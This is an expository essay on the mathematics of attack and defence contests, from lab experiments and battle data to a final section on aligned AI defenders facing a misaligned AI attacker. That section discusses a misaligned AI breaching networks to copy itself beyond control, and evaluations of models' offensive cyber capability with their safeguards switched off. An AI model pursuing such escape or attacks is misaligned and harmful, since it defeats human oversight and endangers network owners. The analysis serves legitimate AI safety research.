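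Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested both predictions on 96 students at Purdue University. A defender won 200 tokens by holding all four targets, and an attacker won 40 or 80 tokens by taking at least one. Each student played under only one of the two rules, for 20 rounds at each size of the attacker's prize, and changed roles halfway through each set of 20. Students faced a randomly chosen opponent every round and did not get back what they spent, whether they won or lost.

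The theory predicts that attackers will strike all four targets every time under the lottery rule and at most one under the auction rule. The predicted breach rates in the table come from the equilibrium formulas.

| Rule and attacker's prize | Breaches, predicted | Breaches, observed | Attacks on at most one target | Defences covering all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery, 40 | 52% | 51% | 54% | 92% |
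| Lottery, 80 | 74% | 68% | 51% | 84% |
| Auction, 40 | 40% | 33% | 89% | 87% |
| Auction, 80 | 69% | 68% | 81% | 62% |

Under the auction rule, the students did roughly what the theory predicts. When the attacker's prize was higher, defenders left all four targets empty 30% of the time, against a predicted 37.5%. Under the lottery rule, attackers concentrated on only some of the targets far too often. They struck all four only 24% of the time with the lower prize and 32% with the higher one.

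Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally aim at only as many targets as they need, which here is one. That habit happens to be right under the auction rule, so the good fit there is weaker evidence that the students understood the game.

Attackers lost little by concentrating on one target. In the lottery equilibrium with the lower prize, an attacker who moved all its force to one target would succeed 44% of the time instead of 52%. When Kovenock and colleagues left out extreme overspending and matched the remaining attacks with randomly chosen defences, attacks on one target earned 3.8 tokens on average and attacks on all four earned 6.7. The difference, about 11 cents at 26 tokens to the dollar, almost disappeared when the overspenders were included.

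Both sides also spent more than predicted, by 21% to 47% under the lottery rule and by roughly 10% to 22% under the auction rule. Defenders' spending under the lottery rule varied widely, although in theory they should choose one fixed amount whenever they defend.

### Fighting for a majority

By contrast, a defender that needs only a majority of fronts can win reliably with a modest advantage. Suppose each side needs at least 51 of 101 fronts and the defender has a 0.6 chance of winning each, which requires R = 1.5 under the lottery rule. The defender wins 60.6 fronts on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so it wins a majority about 98% of the time.

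| Number of fronts | Chance of a majority with 0.6 on each |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

When luck on each front is independent, it averages out over many fronts, so a small lead in force gives a large lead in the chance of winning a majority. With both budgets spread evenly over 101 fronts, R = 1.29 gives the defender a 90% chance of a majority. If a common cause swayed many fronts at once, the luck would average out less and the defender would need a higher R for the same chance.

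Dividing budgets evenly across the fronts is an equilibrium here for any r up to 1. Fan and colleagues argue that, against an opponent who spreads evenly, an uneven division never does better than an even one with the same total. An attacker therefore can't overcome the averaging across fronts by giving up on some and concentrating its force on a bare majority.

Under the auction rule, the defender also needs only a small advantage. If the defender puts D/101 on every front, the attacker must outbid that amount on 51 of them, which takes more than 51/101 of the defender's budget. A defender with R of about 1.98 is therefore certain to hold a majority, even if the attacker can see its allocation. A defender that hides its allocation may need less, but Paarporn and Marden note that researchers have derived formulas for equilibrium strategies only for three fronts.

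Borel and Ville solved the case of three equal fronts and equal budgets in 1938, and Kovenock and Roberson's survey explains why the solution is simple. If both sides use their whole budgets, neither can outbid the other on all three fronts. Each side wins either one or two, so its chance of winning a majority equals the average number of fronts it wins minus one. Any equilibrium strategy for maximizing the average number of fronts won is therefore also an equilibrium strategy for winning a majority.

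### Why fixed plans fail with seven fronts

Averaging has a different effect when the sides pay for their force. Snyder studied this case in 1989, with two equal sides competing for one prize that goes to whoever wins a majority of the fronts. In the equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson's survey attributes to Snyder, each side spends on each lottery front a quarter of the prize times the chance that the other fronts split evenly, which would make that front pivotal. The table shows the results for small numbers of fronts.

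| Fronts | Chance that a front is pivotal | Total spending per side, share of prize | Net result per side, share of prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.375 | 46.9% | 3.1% |
| 7 | 0.3125 | 54.7% | −4.7% |

With seven fronts, each side would spend more than half the prize for an even chance of winning it, and would do better by spending nothing. Klumpp and Polborn proved in 2006 that no equilibrium in fixed amounts exists with seven or more fronts. They found an equilibrium in which each side chooses its total spending at random, spreads it evenly over the fronts, and breaks even on average.

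This is the same failure as on a single front when r exceeds 2. When forces are nearly equal, a small lead changes the chance of winning a majority of n fronts more than it changes the chance of winning one lottery front. The effect is larger by a factor of n times the pivotal chance. That factor is 1.9 with five fronts and 2.2 with seven, so seven lottery fronts decided by majority behave like one front with r = 2.2. With 101 fronts the factor is about 8.

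A gentler rule on each front can offset the averaging. Fan and colleagues calculate that two equal sides still have an equilibrium in fixed amounts if r is at most 0.91 with seven fronts, 0.54 with 21 and 0.25 with 101. They also find that, with unequal sides and an odd number of fronts, such an equilibrium exists exactly when the weaker side wouldn't lose money by following it.

None of this matters when budgets are fixed and unused force is worthless, because neither side can gain by holding force back. The even allocations that give the defender its 98% chance at R = 1.5 remain an equilibrium.

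### When some fronts matter more to the majority

If fronts differ in value and a side needs more than half the total value to win, a front's worth depends on how often it can change the winner. Lake proved in 1978 that, under the lottery rule with equal budgets, each side should divide its force in proportion to the number of winning combinations in which each front is pivotal. Friedman's solution for the count objective divides force in proportion to value, which can be quite wrong here.

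With four fronts worth 35, 30, 25 and 10 points, any two of the first three make a majority. The last is never pivotal, meaning that it never turns a losing combination into a winning one. A side with 120 units should therefore put 40 on each of the first three and nothing on the last. If the values are 45, 25, 20 and 10, the first front is pivotal in six combinations and each of the others in two, so the side should put 60 units on the first and 20 on each of the others.

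*Stochastic Asymmetric Blotto Games* (Duffy and Matros, 2017) tested these predictions on 144 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each student had 120 tokens a round and played 20 rounds under the majority objective and 20 under the count objective. Half the sessions started with the majority objective and half with the count objective. The values stayed the same throughout each session.

| Values of the four fronts | Objective | Predicted tokens | Average tokens |
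| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Majority | 40, 40, 40, 0 | 34.7, 45.1, 35.9, 4.3 |
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Count | 42, 36, 30, 12 | 44.6, 39.7, 27.7, 8.0 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Majority | 60, 20, 20, 20 | 58.9, 22.7, 19.4, 18.9 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Count | 54, 30, 24, 12 | 60.1, 31.8, 19.1, 9.0 |

The front worth 10 points is the clearest test because its value never changed. Students gave it about 19 tokens when it could decide a majority and about 4 when it couldn't. By the last five rounds, they were giving it fewer than 3 tokens when it couldn't decide a majority, though they still put something on it in just over half of their allocations.

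Individual choices were much further from the prediction than the averages were, and they were further from it under the majority objective. Duffy and Matros suggest that the chance of a front being pivotal is harder to work out than a proportional share. Even so, the equilibrium allocation was the best reply to the students' average allocation in all four cases. The two players always had equal budgets, so the results don't show how people compete for a majority when one side is much weaker.

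## Which rule describes a real front?

The lottery rule describes a race exactly. Suppose that a front is a piece of software with one undiscovered flaw, which the attacker exploits if it finds the flaw first and the defender repairs if it does. Each unit of force finds the flaw at the same constant rate λ, so in a short time dt the attacker's a units find it with probability λa·dt, and the defender's d units with probability λd·dt. The flaw is still undiscovered at time t with probability e^(−λ(a + d)t). The attacker's chance of being first is therefore the integral, over all times t from zero, of

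λa × e^(−λ(a + d)t),

which is a / (a + d). The rate λ cancels, so a flaw that is harder to find prolongs the race without changing the odds.

*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes a related result by Baye and Hoppe. Firms pay for experiments, each of which produces an idea, and the firm with the best idea wins a patent. Suppose one firm runs x experiments and its rivals run y in total. If all the experiments are equally promising, the best idea is equally likely to come from any of them, so the firm wins with probability x / (x + y).

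Both arguments assume that doubling the force doubles the rate of search. If searchers duplicate each other's work, so that x units search only at a rate proportional to x^r with r below 1, the race gives the ratio rule with that r. The first argument also assumes instant repairs. If a repair takes time T, the attacker can still find the flaw in the meantime, and its chance becomes

1 − (d / (a + d)) × e^(−λaT).

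When 1 attacking unit faces 5 defending units, a repair that takes a tenth of the attacker's average search time raises the attacker's chance of winning from 0.17 to 0.25.

### Several flaws or several steps

Software usually has more than one flaw. If there are m independent flaws and the attacker needs to be first to only one, its chance is

1 − (d / (a + d))^m.

If the attacker has 1 unit against the defender's 5 and there are ten flaws, the attacker's chance of winning is 0.84. The defender would need 54 units instead of 5 to bring that chance back to one in six. The calculation is the same as for holding m lottery fronts at once, except that all the flaws are on a single front. The chance still depends only on the ratio of the forces, but the rule favours the attacker, who wins 99.9% of the time when the forces are equal.

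An attack may instead require several steps in sequence. Suppose the first side to complete k steps wins, and each side completes steps at a constant rate proportional to its force. The attacker then completes the next step with probability a / (a + d), and the first side to reach k steps also completes most of the first 2k − 1. The race is therefore equivalent to a majority contest over 2k − 1 lottery rounds, in which the chance of winning rises more steeply with the force ratio than in a single round.

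| Steps needed | Chance for 1 unit against 5 | Steepness r when forces are nearly equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 3.5 |

Extra flaws help the attacker, whereas extra steps help whichever side is stronger.

### Fights to the end

Frederick Lanchester's equations, published during the First World War, lead to the auction rule. In the version for aimed fire, every surviving soldier keeps hitting enemy soldiers at a constant rate. If the two armies have x and y soldiers, and their soldiers have effectiveness α and β, the losses are

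dx/dt = −βy and dy/dt = −αx.

The quantity αx² − βy² stays constant during the fight because αx² and βy² fall at the same rate. If it is positive at the start, the first army still has soldiers when the second has none. So if both armies fight to the end, the one with the larger starting strength, √α·x for the first and √β·y for the second, is certain to win. When the soldiers are equally effective, an army of 6 units beats an army of 4 and has about 4.5 units left.

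Because an army's strength depends on the square of its numbers, an army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to match its opponent. In Lanchester's other version, soldiers cannot aim at particular enemies, and twice the effectiveness is enough. Both versions give the auction rule once each side's force is weighted by its effectiveness. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) therefore treats Lanchester's model as the limit of the ratio rule as r goes to infinity.

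Hwang (2009) warns in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* that this can mislead. Lanchester's equations approximate a random process, and the approximation is good only when the armies are large and not too evenly matched. In a random version, chance determines which side suffers the next casualty, but the average casualty rates are the same as in Lanchester's equations. The table gives the larger army's chance of winning when soldiers are equally effective.

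| Soldiers | Lottery rule | Random unaimed fire | Random aimed fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 against 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 60 against 40 | 0.60 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 510 against 500 | 0.505 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

A fight between large armies closely follows the auction rule unless their sizes are nearly equal. Chance matters much more in a skirmish with the same ratio of forces, so no single value of r fits both.

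### Noise in effective strength

Luck can also affect a whole front at once, through weather, surprise or a commander's mistake. Suppose each side's force is multiplied by a random factor and the larger product wins. Hirshleifer and Riley showed in 1992 that this gives the lottery rule if the factors follow an exponential distribution. Jia later found the distribution that gives the ratio rule for any r.

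The larger r is, the less luck matters. The ratio rule results when the logarithm of the ratio of the two sides' factors follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of about 1.81/r. At r = 1, luck one standard deviation in a side's favour multiplies its relative strength by about 6. The multiplier falls to 2.5 at r = 2 and 1.2 at r = 10. As the noise disappears, r goes to infinity and the larger force always wins.

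Noise can also be added to each side's force instead of multiplying it, and the chance of winning then depends on the difference between the forces. Levine and Mattozzi (2022) note in *Success in contests* that if the noise is normally distributed, this rule also approaches the auction rule as the variance falls to zero.

The steepness also depends on what the model counts as force. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, point out that a side produces military strength from economic inputs. If strength grows with the square root of spending, a front with r = 2 when force is measured as strength has r = 1 when it is measured as spending.

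### The axioms behind the ratio rule

Skaperdas's 1996 derivation of the ratio rule doesn't describe any particular process. It starts from properties that a rule for any number of contestants might have:

- **Probability.** The chances add up to 1, so there are no draws.
- **Monotonicity.** Extra force raises a contestant's own chance and lowers the others'.
- **Anonymity.** Contestants who swap forces also swap chances, so nobody has a home advantage.
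- **Consistency.** A contest among a few of the contestants preserves the relative odds that they had in the full contest.
- **Independence.** The result of that smaller contest doesn't depend on the force of anyone outside it.

Together these axioms imply that each contestant's chance is f(x) divided by the sum of f over all contestants, for some increasing function f. The ratio rule needs one more axiom, scale invariance, which says that multiplying every force by the same number c leaves each contestant's chance unchanged. The ratio f(cx)/f(x) must then be the same for every x, and the only increasing functions with this property are powers of x.

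Scale invariance is a strong assumption. It fails in the random version of Lanchester's model, where a force of 60 is much more likely to beat 40 than a force of 6 is to beat 4. Consistency and independence restrict the rule only by requiring it to extend to contests with three or more sides. A front with two sides can satisfy all the other axioms without following the ratio rule, for example if the winner is whoever takes the majority of three lottery rounds.

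If these assumptions hold, the axioms leave only r to estimate. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with luck*, shows that r = 1 is the only steepness at which contestants neither gain nor lose by merging or splitting their forces. This fits the race for a flaw, where two independent searchers do as well as one searcher with their combined force.

### When the difference in force matters

Hirshleifer's alternative to the ratio rule makes the chance of the side with x units

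p(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))),

where k measures how decisive a lead is. In Skaperdas's framework, this rule follows from replacing scale invariance with the axiom that adding the same amount to every force changes nothing.

Under the ratio rule, a side that spends nothing is certain to lose to an opponent who spends anything. Under Hirshleifer's rule, it keeps a chance of 1 / (1 + e^(ky)) against an opponent who spends y, so surrender is possible in equilibrium when spending is optional. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two sides value a prize at 400 and 100, and k is 0.04. The first side spends about 66 and the second spends nothing, but the second still gets 6.7% of the prize. Hirshleifer argues that a country that surrenders seldom loses everything, because finding and extracting all the spoils takes effort.

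That argument works better for a share of spoils than for a chance of a breach. In the running example with k = 0.5 and 5 defending units on every front, an attacker who sent no force would win 7.6 fronts on average. A defender who needed to hold all 100 would almost certainly fail even without being attacked. The difference rule therefore makes little sense for a front that can fall only to an active attacker.

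Hirshleifer expects the ratio rule to suit idealised battles, with uniform ground, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expects the difference rule to suit conflicts with places of refuge, poor information and a victor who may become tired or distracted. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterises a family of intermediate rules that satisfy a mixture of the two invariance axioms.

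### Luck that doesn't depend on force

Yu keeps the ratio form but adds a constant for luck. When the two sides are equally lucky, the chance of the side with x units is

p(x, y) = (b + x^r) / (2b + x^r + y^r).

With b = 1 and r = 1, a side with no units has a one-in-seven chance of winning against 5. The effect of b shrinks as both forces grow. One unit against 5 wins with probability 0.25, but 100 against 500 wins with probability 0.168, almost the same as under the lottery rule.

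Yu derives the formula by weakening scale invariance. When a contestant who has spent nothing starts spending, each rival's chance of winning falls by some percentage. For any two contestants, Yu's axiom requires only that the ratio of the percentage reductions they cause each other stays the same when all forces grow in proportion. Full scale invariance, combined with Yu's other axioms, would force b to be zero, so a side that spends nothing would have no chance.

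In Levine and Mattozzi's generalised auction rule, the larger force wins with a fixed probability q, no matter how much larger it is. This probability is above one half but may be below 1, and they suggest that the smaller force's remaining chance could represent corruption in an election. With q = 0.9, the attacker in the running example would take 18 fronts instead of 10, and the defender could not hold more than 90 on average, however large its advantage.

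### Estimates from land battles

Few researchers have tried to measure steepness. Hwang used 315 battles from seventeenth-century Europe and 188 engagements from the Second World War. The method, logistic regression, finds the r that best fits

log odds of winning = r × ln(x/y) + adjustments for the armies and, in the older data, the war.

Each battle has a winner and a loser, so Hwang picked one of the two sides at random and recorded its result.

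| Data | Measure of force | Estimated r | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seventeenth century | Number of soldiers | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Second World War | Ratio of combat power | 3.42 | 0.68 |

With a two-to-one lead, the estimated chance of winning is 62% in the older battles and 91% in the newer ones. To hold 90% of many equal fronts, a defender needs R = 23 under the older estimate (r = 0.70), but only about 5 under the newer one (r = 3.42) if it can hide its allocation. The usual 95% range for the older estimate of r is 0.47 to 0.94, so the required R could be anywhere from about 10 to 110.

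The two data sets measure force differently, so the higher r in the newer one doesn't by itself show that war became more decisive. A count of soldiers leaves out their weapons and skill, and the effects of these omitted factors look like luck, which lowers the estimate of r. Combat power is meant to include more of what matters. But if the analysts who rated it were influenced by knowing who won, the newer estimate is too high.

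Hwang also tested whether the ratio or the difference matters, using a formula that includes both rules as special cases. Its parameter is 0 for the difference rule and 1 for the ratio rule. The estimate from the seventeenth-century data was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which fits the ratio rule and is far from the difference rule. The Second World War data contained only ratios, so Hwang couldn't run the test on them.

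*On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) studied battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout. Leadership, morale and surprise also mattered, and in a model that counts only soldiers, they would appear as noise.

### Why the estimates are hard to trust

Commanders choose where to fight, and an outnumbered general usually attacks only with some other advantage, such as surprise or better troops. The outnumbered attackers in the records are therefore an unusually strong group, which lowers the estimate of r and makes numbers look less important than they are. Hwang's adjustments for armies and wars can't correct for an advantage specific to one battle.

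The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) contains a possible exception to ratio rules that treat both sides alike. Such rules give the smaller force no better than even odds, but attackers with less than half the defender's force won 54% of their battles, although there were only 13 such cases.

The Dupuy Institute's twentieth-century data look more regular. Its *Category Force Ratios* covers 672 engagements from 1904 to 1991. Attackers with between a quarter and half of the defender's force won 22% of the time, and the lottery rule would give 20% to 33%. Those with at least half but less than equal force won 42%, and the rule would give 33% to 50%. But the first group has only nine cases, and these commanders also chose which battles to fight.

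Jia and colleagues also point out that forces respond to events during a fight. A losing side may send reinforcements, for example, so the outcome affects the measured force as well as the reverse. In a study of professional basketball, Jia dropped games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches often rest their best players once a game is decided. Battle records rarely allow such a clean correction. The standard formulas are also hard to tell apart. One survey that Jia and colleagues cite concluded that a reliable statistical test between two of them would need an unrealistic amount of data.

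More recent work has tried to isolate cause and effect, but for whole conflicts rather than individual fronts. According to the Kiel Institute's *Empirical Study* (2025), which covers more than 700 conflicts between 1977 and 2013, raising military spending by 10% of GDP increases a side's chance of success by 32 percentage points. This is strong evidence that resources matter, but it doesn't give a value for r, which depends on both sides' forces.

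A war need not follow the same rule as its battles. Häfner (2012), in *Clausewitz on Auctions*, models each battle as an auction in which the combatants' valuations are private, and the war as a tug-of-war between two teams. In this model, the war as a whole follows a ratio-type rule.

### Is the noise real?

Some hold that the winner-takes-all rule would fit a model that included every relevant factor. On this view, an upset shows that something was missing from the model, such as better training or a hidden path through the hills. Others regard chance as part of conflict itself, which no list of factors would remove. Paarporn and Marden take a practical position, using winner-takes-all as the standard rule but observing that many real contests also depend on quality, reputation and earlier investment.

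Skaperdas and Vaidya's model of a court case, summarised by Jia and colleagues, shows how either rule can describe the same front, depending on what the contestants know. Two parties spend money on evidence, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is above a threshold. If the parties know the threshold and the judge's initial opinion, an auction rule weighted towards one side applies. If they are uncertain about the initial opinion, their chances follow a smooth rule, which can be a weighted lottery rule.

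For a player dividing a budget, noise is whatever neither side can know or control when it commits its force. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) models some of what happens afterwards by letting the two sides choose tactics on each front. With the count objective and forces in whole units, this game always has an equilibrium that a computer can find efficiently, but it may have none if forces are divisible.

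The source of the noise matters most when one side can learn something the other can't. Suppose the lottery rule holds in the running example only because hidden local conditions multiply each side's strength. An attacker who can't observe these conditions takes 16.7 fronts from a defender with 5 units on each. An attacker who could observe them would send just enough units to win the fronts that require the fewest, and its 100 units would take about half of the 100 fronts. If the luck arises only during the fight, as in a race between random searches, the attacker can't observe it in advance and still takes 16.7 fronts.

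## What do the two rules imply for AI defenders facing a misaligned AI attacker?

Suppose both sides compete using computing power. The defender runs aligned AI systems, which share human aims, to guard 100 equally valuable targets such as company networks. The attacker is a misaligned AI system that uses its own compute to break in. A defender with advantage R has R / (R + 1) of the two sides' combined compute. The table converts the requirements from earlier sections into these shares, which are calculated from those sections' formulas and are not a published result.

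| Defender's goal | Rule on each target | R needed | Share of compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold 90 targets on average | Auction, hidden allocation | 5 | 83% |
| Hold 90 targets on average | Lottery | 9 | 90% |
| Hold 90 targets on average | Auction, visible allocation | 9.1 | 90% |
| Hold all 100 with 90% probability | Auction, fixed budgets | 95 | 99.0% |
| Hold all 100 with 90% probability | Auction, expected-budget version | 500 | 99.8% |
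| Hold all 100 with 90% probability | Lottery | 949 | 99.9% |

The choice of objective matters much more than the choice of rule. If a breach at one company doesn't harm the others, the count objective applies, and aligned systems can keep 90% of the targets with five sixths to nine tenths of the compute, depending on the rule. If a single breach would let the attacker copy itself beyond anyone's control, the defender must hold every target. Under the lottery rule, an attacker with a thousandth of the compute would still have about a 10% chance of success.

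### The strategy-stealing assumption

These shares bear on whether aligned AI systems could compete successfully with misaligned ones. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world in which unaligned AI controls some of the resources and humans control the rest. The assumption is that humans with the same resources as an unaligned AI can use an analogous strategy to gain about as much flexible long-run influence, meaning influence that people can decide later how to use.

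The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so the second player can't have one.

Christiano uses the assumption to support an argument by Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher. If humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, humans could split into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI and equally able to pursue influence. By symmetry, every group should end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves humans with 99% of the total.

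The lottery rule with a count objective gives exactly this result, because a defender with 99% of the compute holds 99% of the targets on average. The defender can also carry out the copying step literally, by using the scaled-up copy of its opponent's allocation described earlier.

Under the auction rule, the richer side holds a larger share of the targets than of the compute. A defender with 90% of the compute holds 94.4% of the targets, and the attacker gets 5.6% instead of 10%. Taylor's 99 groups would still get equal shares if they competed separately, but they would hold more in total if they pooled their compute. At a steepness of r = 1/2, pooling would reduce their total, because a single defender with 99% of the compute holds only 91% of the targets.

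These differences would compound if the targets contained the compute. Suppose that both sides contest every target in each round, and each side's compute in the next round is proportional to the targets it has just won. The table shows how the attacker's share of compute would change from its starting value in the running example, using the average result of each round.

| Rule | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
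| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 1/2 | 16.7% | 30.9% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| Lottery rule (r = 1) | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Auction rule, hidden allocation | 16.7% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 2.9% |

Only the lottery rule preserves the initial shares. The auction rule gradually eliminates a weak attacker, and the gentler rule moves both sides towards equality.

When the defender must hold every target, its chance of success is no longer proportional to its share of compute. Under the lottery rule, a defender with 99% of the compute has only a 37% chance of holding all 100 targets. Stealing the attacker's strategy doesn't help, because it is a strategy for winning one target and the defender needs all of them.

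### Christiano's exceptions and the replies

Christiano thinks the assumption is mostly true but lists several ways it could fail. The one that stands out most to him is that people may not be able to build aligned systems as capable as unaligned ones. Equal resources then wouldn't bring equal influence, and in an allocation game, each attacking unit would count for more than each defending unit.

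Unaligned AI may also care more about the distant future than people do. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. The advantage acts like a cut in the defender's budget. If people have 90% of the compute but commit only half of it to the contest, R falls from 9 to 4.5, and their share of the targets under the lottery rule falls from 90% to 82%.

Two other exceptions, recklessness and fragility, concern the two sides' objectives. An unaligned system may accept risks of catastrophe that people would not (recklessness), and it may not need a liveable world, as people do (fragility). Christiano doesn't consider recklessness a big problem, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. But if people must prevent every catastrophe and an opponent needs to cause only one, the contest is closer to one where the defender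 must hold every target than to one scored by the number of targets held.

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, questioned the copying step in the comments, arguing that an aligned AI that serves its users' short-term preferences has no fixed long-term goal, so it can't simply run the same planning procedure as an unaligned AI that has one. Christiano replied that the aligned AI can look for plans that would be useful for many different long-term goals, and so gain influence that its users can direct later, without observing or copying its opponent.

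Wei Dai suggested further exceptions. An unaligned AI might follow a plan too obscure for humans to understand and approve, or deliberately choose methods that humans would refuse to copy, such as running computations that suffer. Some people might also build AI to kill everyone. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage, but was unsure whether an AI could deliberately make its strategy impossible to copy.

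A later reviewer of the post drew the opposite conclusion from Christiano's list of exceptions. The reviewer took them to show that the assumption is mostly false, because an unaligned force would have enough strategic and tactical advantages to achieve more than its resources would suggest. Christiano and the reviewer disagree about how large the exceptions are, and neither puts a number on them.

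### What happens when both sides invest more

Doubling both budgets doesn't change either side's chances under any rule that depends only on the ratio of forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that total investment often matters. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth in both sides' investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call OD-scaling (offensive-then-defensive).

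Their cyberattack model starts with N undiscovered flaws in the defender's software. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the two sides search independently. The attacker can use any flaw that it has found and the defender has not. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, and neither exceeds N, the attacker ends up with an average of

A × (1 − D/N)

usable flaws. The table applies this formula to 100 flaws with R fixed at 5.

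| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Usable flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.00 |
| 15 | 75 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 |

At first, the defender has found so few flaws that the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. The attacker's result peaks when the defender has found half of the flaws. It then falls to zero, because the number of flaws is finite and the defender eventually finds them all.

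In the invasion model, the attacker needs some multiple of the defender's force to break through at a point on the line, and each point has room for a limited amount of force. The defender spreads its force evenly, and the attacker fills as many points as it can. With ten points, room for one unit at each, and a required ratio of two to one, 0.8 attacking units get through when each side has 1 unit. When each side has 2 or 3 units, 1.2 get through, and when each has 5, none do.

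Both models resemble the auction rule at each target, since the two forces there determine the outcome with certainty. They differ in whether there is a limit on how much force a target can absorb. Without a limit, the defender needs n times the attacker's budget to secure all n targets, but with one, a fixed total is enough however much the attacker has.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce OD-scaling:

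- A fully defended point yields the attacker almost nothing.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any point.

The lottery rule violates the first condition, because no finite defence reduces the attacker's chance to zero. A limit on force would then help the attacker. Suppose neither side can use more than 5 units on a target in the running example. The defender is already at the limit, so when both budgets double, only the attacker can use its extra units. The attacker then takes 28.6 targets on average instead of 16.7, and with enough compute it would take half of them.

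Whether more compute on both sides helps AI defenders therefore depends on whether they can finish the job. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender who repeatedly tests an AI system and repairs the failures it finds. If there are N possible attacks and each unresolved one has at least a probability ε of discovery in every round, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most

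N × (1 − ε)^t.

If there are 1,000 possible attacks and a defender has a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 1,152 rounds are enough to find and repair them all with 99% probability. Doubling the number of attacks adds only about 70 rounds. This assumes that every repair works and that later updates don't undo it.

The conclusion changes if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because the system accepts longer conversations or gains new tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender can eventually cover each attack even though some other attack is always open. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise expect automated flaw-finding to favour defence in the long run only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear. They add that both sides' tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

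### Measurements of attack against compute

Recent tests of AI systems show how success at attacking rises with compute. If the defence is fixed and the ratio rule holds, the log odds of success should rise linearly with the logarithm of the attacker's compute, with slope r. The measured slope is therefore a first estimate of the steepness r.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on simulated attacks. Many are capture-the-flag tasks, where a model must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. AISI measures compute in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens allowed, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage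 points.

About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only with a budget between 10 and 50 million tokens. Even at the 50 million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average. To illustrate the risk of testing with small budgets, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Those two rates correspond to an r of about 0.65.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the token limit. Five models also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps to the final objective, using up to 100 million tokens. Three of them were still improving at the end.

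AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gains by the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14, a sevenfold gain for twenty times the compute. To model a contest between an attacker's budget and a defender's, we would also need to know how many hours each unit of the defender's compute adds to an attack.

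Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured budgets in dollars. The model DeepSeek v4 Flash made three attempts at each of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. It solved 76.1% with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10, which corresponds to an r of about 0.72.

At r = 0.7, a defender would need 96% of the compute to hold 90% of its targets. But these slopes are weak evidence of how steep a real front is, because each curve averages over tasks of different difficulty, and an average can rise gently even if every task has a sharp threshold. For example, no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An attacker who could tell which targets have low thresholds would attack those first and do much better than the average curve suggests.

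The test conditions also favoured persistence. In the tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, models received feedback from the program on whether they had succeeded, and they could keep trying. Nobody repaired flaws or removed intruders while they did, so extra compute allowed more search against defences that stayed the same.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test from December 2026, a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The news report *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes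 and cost about $50.

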